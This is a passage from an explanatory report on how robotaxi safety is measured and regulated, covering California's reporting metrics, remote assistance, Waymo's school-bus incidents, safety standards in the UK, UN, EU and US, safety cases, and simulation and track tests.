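This count could reveal unreliable equipment, such as sensors that keep dropping out, but not bad decisions by a car that is working as designed. The California DMV also counts only failures that make a test driver take over. Waymo's cars had no test driver on board when they passed the school buses, so none of those cases would have counted. A company could lower its total by testing less with safety drivers, or by describing doubtful takeovers as precautions.

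#### Immobilized vehicles

Of the measures in the list, the number of immobilized cars comes closest to measuring blocked streets. However, a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives away doesn't count, because nobody had to drive it. Many of the cars that stalled in the San Francisco power cut may have been in this group. The definition also ignores what the car was blocking, so a car that holds up a fire engine counts the same as one on an empty street.

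A company could improve its figure by hiring more remote assistants, which would get traffic moving again but would not improve the software. The definition also favors companies that use remote assistance over those that use remote driving. A stop doesn't count if a stuck Waymo starts again after a remote assistant advises it, but it does if a Tesla employee remotely steers a stuck car out of the same lane.

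#### Hard braking

To count, braking must reduce the car's speed by at least about 7 miles per hour (3.1 m/s), with a deceleration of about half the acceleration of gravity. At exactly 5 m/s², half a second of braking reduces the speed by only 2.5 m/s, so the braking has to be harder or last slightly longer.

Hard braking is much more common than crashes, so a change in its rate shows up sooner. A car that often brakes hard may be noticing hazards late, or it may be responding well to drivers who cut in front of it. The count includes both cases without distinguishing them.

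The speed limit rule leaves out slower streets, including many where pedestrians and children are most common. The measure also leaves out commercial service, as the old disengagement reports did.

A company could reduce its count of hard-braking events by making its cars brake more gently, which could be dangerous. From 35 miles per hour, a car that never brakes harder than 4.9 m/s² needs about 82 feet to stop, compared with about 50 feet at 8 m/s². A car that doesn't notice a hazard also adds nothing to the count because it doesn't brake, even if it drives through a closed construction zone at full speed.

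#### Miles

California's mileage figures could help outsiders calculate crash rates for companies that publish nothing. But a company can lower these rates, like any based on total mileage, by adding easy miles.

#### Police notices

Of the five measures, police notices come closest to covering the school-bus problem. Until this year, California police could not ticket a car without a driver. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that officers in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and couldn't issue a ticket. Since July 1, 2026, an officer can issue a notice to the company, which must tell the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thinks the driving put people at risk, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. Even a complete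 record of these notices would so far cover only about five months.

The number of notices depends on where the police are and what they choose to pursue. A company could receive fewer because its cars drive better or because they operate where there are fewer patrols. The Austin school-bus cases came to light partly because the buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Koopman told Rodriguez that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what the notices lead to.

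### Remote help

A request for remote assistance is an intervention in the broad sense, but it doesn't appear in any crash rate or in California's new list, unless the car ends up immobilized.

Companies are reluctant to reveal how often their cars need remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven of them in February 2026, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The best public figure is still Hubbard's figure for Waymo in California, which is one remote-assistance stop every 206 miles, or about one every 25 rides. Based on Bloomberg's estimate of about 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, each car stopped for help a little less than once a day on average.

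Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car stops for help once a day, each assistant handles fewer than two stops an hour, so the assistants are clearly not driving the cars remotely. But if 700 cars stop within a few minutes of each other, each assistant has ten cars waiting. This is roughly what happened during the San Francisco power cut.

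A company could lower its rate of requests for help by programming its cars to guess when they are unsure, so a lower rate would not necessarily mean better software. It would be more useful to know how long the cars wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong.

A remote assistant's wrong answer contributed to one of the school-bus cases. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car sent the assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

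The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff argue that this case casts doubt on that. His staff also ask whether the assistant held a US driver's license, because about half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a local license. But the NTSB says this assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake. California now requires remote assistants to hold a valid driver's license, according to Sidley.

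Markey's staff also asked about latency, the delay between the car and the person helping it. Waymo reported an average of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. Motional, another developer, reported 300 for information traveling from the car to the assistant. These delays matter little when the car is stopped and waiting for advice, but more when the person is steering. The Markey report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, which gave Markey no latency figures, allows its remote staff to drive at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds.

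## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

A car has to drive millions of miles before anyone can measure its crash rate, so regulators don't have that rate when they decide whether to allow the car on the road. They also disagree about how safe it should be. The table converts the four main proposals into fatal crashes, using US figures for 2024.

| Bar | Who proposes it | Vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
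|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | Researchers at RAND, among others | Below 1.69 |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | UK law and new UN rules | Below about 1.34 |
| Free of unreasonable risk | Waymo, the EU and the UN | No number |
| Four to five times as safe as human drivers | People in a Chinese survey | About 0.34 to 0.42 |

The average of 1.34 excludes drunk drivers but still includes sober people who were speeding, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful and competent driver should do better. The strictest standard comes from a 2019 study by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, which found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

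Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes could plausibly be from 0.09 to 2.7, so we can't tell from its record on deaths which of these bars it meets. Its record on injuries is clearer. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, which exceeds even the survey's bar. For crashes worth reporting to the police, the ratio is only about three, based on IIHS figures.

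Waymo uses "absence of unreasonable risk" as the standard for its release decisions. The phrase comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for car electronics, which defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". Under Waymo's standard, driving past stopped school buses can count as an unreasonable risk even if the car hits no one, a problem that a crash rate would miss. But the definition doesn't settle who makes the judgment, and it sets no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't easily show that a company has failed to meet it.

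### The bar in UK law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

A lower crash rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total. If self-driving cars had 20% fewer crashes per mile than the drivers they replaced, but cheap rides led people to travel 30% further, there would be 4% more crashes.

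The Statement of Safety Principles, which will set the UK's safety standard for self-driving cars, is not yet in force, and ministers can't authorize a car until both Houses of Parliament approve it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, contains a draft with ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government hopes to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

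The Law Commissions, which advise the government on legal reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful driver standard and 39% opposed it.

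The UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already judges human drivers by this standard. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and because it would go beyond the UN's rules and delay cars that the department expects to save lives.

"Careful and competent" is not well defined either. People at the department's public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous and described careful driving by how a driver behaves, not by crash statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

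The department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage cut in collisions, because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, local police records are unreliable in places, and crash data arrive only after approval. The department plans to judge how cars behave before approving them, then report on the whole fleet's safety every year.

The department's evidence doesn't meet the standard in its own draft. The draft says that any comparison with people should use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, but nobody has a crash rate for that group. The department cites Waymo's 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which is a comparison with all drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, including drunk and distracted ones.

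### The UN, the EU and the United States

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved two parallel sets of rules in June 2026. The first is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law. Twelve parties, including the United States, the EU, China and the UK, voted for it and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The second is a UN Regulation for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals.

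The UN Regulation requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30 gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an expected wait of about a month.

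Manufacturers may have considerable freedom to decide what a careful driver is. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applied the careful-driver standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One company could compare its car with a simulated reference driver, while another could assess its car's behavior.

The EU has had its own rules since 2022. Manufacturers must document that their system is "free of unreasonable safety risks", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. As adopted, the regulation also suggested an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, or between a quarter and a third of the 2024 US rate. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for the EU's minimum to become stricter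 over time and to cover serious injuries as well as deaths.

The United States has no national standard for how safe a self-driving car must be. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and air bags, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect. In July 2026 the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

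The American vote for the global regulation doesn't commit the country to adopting it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that can't incorporate such a rule has to notify the UN forum and give its reasons.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe enough. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

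Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that versions of the bill from 2017 and 2021 never became law, and that US courts strictly enforce a rule that federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms". An objective standard is much easier to write for stopping distance than for the quality of an argument. Sidley also suggested that Congress might fold the bill into a larger transportation package. By June, the House committee responsible for car safety had passed part of its section of that package, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

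### Should cars go on the road before they are very safe?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. They modeled three policies that would allow self-driving cars onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They tested each policy in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. In the long run, the 10% policy saved the most lives in every future, by more than half a million in some.

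If self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers did a tenth of American driving, they would prevent about 390 of the country's roughly 39,000 road deaths a year, or 1,950 over five years. The model also assumes that self-driving cars improve as they drive more, so introducing them early makes later cars safer.

Waymo's record gives little support to that second assumption. The company first estimated that its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. Its later estimate, over 271.3 million miles, was 82% fewer. The early figure comes from only about three crashes, and Waymo has since entered new cities, so its software may have improved even though the percentage did not. But Waymo did most of its early learning in simulation and with safety drivers, so a company may not need to sell mediocre cars to the public to build good ones.

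A 10% rule would also be nearly impossible to apply. RAND itself had earlier calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to show that a fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, and a 10% improvement would take several times more. A regulator who approved a car because it seemed 10% safer could easily approve one that was more dangerous than a human driver.

#### Who bears the risk

Total road deaths can fall while the danger to some people rises. Suppose self-driving cars reduced a city's road deaths from 100 to 80 a year, but pedestrian deaths rose from 15 to 20. People in cars would be safer, but some of the risk would have shifted to people on foot. Under the UK's draft, self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

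Waymo's data show no sign of such a shift. Compared with human drivers, its cars had at least 82% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, with cyclists and with motorcycles. However, Waymo doesn't break these results down by age or disability, and its cars have been in too few fatal crashes to check whether the risk of death has shifted.

#### Negligent driving

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. A court wouldn't acquit a driver who ran a red light and hit someone just because that driver had been safe for 20 years. In their view, a company should answer for each dangerous act, as a human driver would.

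This is a strong argument for investigating individual incidents, such as Waymo's school-bus violations, even when the crash rate is low. It is a weaker argument for keeping the cars off the road, since human drivers also drive negligently and, based on the injury data, appear to hurt people more often. Regulators can require a company to fix a fault without shutting down its whole service.

#### Loss of trust

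Early crashes could turn the public against the technology and delay better cars. In the example above, early release saved 1,950 lives over five years. If the cars later became 80% safer than people, the same share of driving would prevent about 3,120 deaths a year. A scandal that kept those cars off the road for eight months would therefore cancel out the lives saved by early release.

So far, the damage from serious crashes has been limited to individual companies. Cruise lost its permits after its 2023 crash and never recovered, but Waymo has driven more than 260 million driverless miles since then. That is only one example, and a much worse failure might lead regulators to stop every company.

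### Safety cases

Before a car has a crash record, a company can use a safety case to argue that the car is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for such cases for the UK's defense laboratory. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim that a system is adequately safe is too vague to check, so the company divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support or refute it.

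For a robotaxi, one of the smaller claims might be that the car waits for a school bus with its stop arm out. The company could offer track tests and simulations as evidence, but it would also have to argue that the results apply to real streets.

Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. If the claim is that the car stops for school buses, a video of it driving past a stopped one would be evidence that the claim is false. Other defeaters, such as a software update since the tests, only weaken the support for a claim. Waymo's school-bus violations in 2025 began after such an update.

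A company that writes its own safety case has little incentive to search hard for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Bloomfield and colleagues list incomplete cases, personal bias and too little testing among the common sources of doubt.

Since April 2026, the California DMV has required companies to prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The agency found that no single standard covers automated driving, so companies choose their own methods and explain them. They submit a description of the safety case but don't have to include all the evidence, which the agency thought could be too technical and lengthy. Officials therefore start from the applicant's own summary, though they can ask for more information about incidents on public roads. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to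 Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

California also requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to offer a commercial service with cars. Human drivers would average 0.17 police-reported crashes over 50,000 miles. Even a fleet that crashed ten times as often would have a 19% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Testing over the minimum distance can reveal a very bad system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

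### A simulated attentive driver

A company can also use simulation to compare its software with a careful driver. Waymo calls its simulated driver NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. The model estimates when such a driver would recognize that something was going wrong and how they would then brake or steer. Waymo based the reaction times on how real drivers respond in traffic conflicts.

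In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested this model on reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the person who had not started the conflict with the simulated driver, then with Waymo's software. Waymo's earlier simulations, in which the software avoided 82% of crashes that someone else had started, used a different set of crashes.

| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
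|---|---|---|
| Simulated attentive driver | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and the simulated driver avoided 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in injury risk was larger, since 7% of the original risk remained with the software and 16% with the simulated driver.

The simulated driver is better than any real one in one respect, because it always watches the road. But it reacts only once a conflict has started. A careful driver also prevents conflicts, for example by slowing down near a parked van that might hide a child. The UK Department for Transport says that an ideal driver like the simulated one may resemble a careful and competent driver "under some definitions".

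Waymo built both the software and the human model, so its assumptions affect both results. If the simulated driver had braked a little earlier or harder, it might have matched the software. Like the earlier simulations, the study doesn't show how often Waymo's software would make mistakes of its own.

### The Michigan driving test

Researchers can also test a car without the company's help. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out a two-part driving test developed at the University of Michigan. They used it mainly on Autoware, open-source self-driving software popular with researchers.

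The first part resembles a driver's license exam. It covers 14 skills, such as making a left turn across traffic, in city driving at up to 30 miles per hour in good weather. The team based the scenarios on recordings of real traffic and set each at several levels of difficulty, measured by how hard the car had to brake. It ran every case three times, and the car failed a skill if it collided even once.

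Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It could follow another car and stop at a red light, but it failed to handle turns, roundabouts and pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. It crashed in 79% of the runs with those pedestrians, but in only 2.6% of its left turns across traffic.

For the second part, the team simulated whole laps of the university's test track with other cars on it. Because crashes are so rare in normal traffic, the researchers made dangerous behavior by other drivers more common and then corrected for it in the results. If cars cut in 1,000 times as often as they would on a real road, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

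Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about one every 330 miles. Michigan's human drivers have about three per million miles, so Autoware crashed roughly 1,000 times as often. Tripling the human rate to allow for unreported crashes would still leave Autoware's more than 300 times as high. To check the simulator, the team ran it with only simulated human drivers, who had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate.

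The result doesn't apply to Waymo or Tesla, whose software is different. It also doesn't cover detecting other road users, because the team gave Autoware their exact positions. The crash rate would probably have been higher if the software had needed to detect them with its own sensors.

The laps revealed faults that fixed scenarios would probably miss. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck only when another car entered at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the team reported it. Faults like this are a reason for caution about the UK's plan, which assumes that cars that behave well in tests will be safe as a fleet.

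The team also tried two of the skills on a real track with a Tesla running FSD version 12.5.5. The Tesla passed all ten tests, stopping for a car turning left across its path and for a child-sized dummy crossing the road. The trial showed that outsiders can run the test on a commercial car. But it gave little evidence of how safe that car is, because ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

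### Who checks the evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Whether the company has considered the main hazards and can support its claims | Regulators, who in California start from a description |
| Fixed driving tests | Whether the car can handle particular situations | Any tester with a car and a track |
| Simulated traffic | A rough crash rate and some unexpected faults, if the simulation is realistic | Outsiders if the software is open, otherwise mostly the company |
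| Reconstructed crashes | Whether the software would avoid crashes that people have had | In Waymo's case, the company's own researchers |
| Crash record | How often the cars actually crash, after enough miles | Outside researchers, if the company publishes its mileage |

The UN's new regulation requires manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world driving, because no single method is enough (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, 2026). It relies more on safety cases, company safety procedures and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulators who doubt a claim may demand audits, demonstrations or further tests, according to Sidley.

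Under the American bill, officials would have less opportunity to check companies' safety cases, and might never read some of them. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, objected that companies would not have to routinely submit their safety cases to NHTSA or the Department of Transportation, Smart Cities Dive reported.
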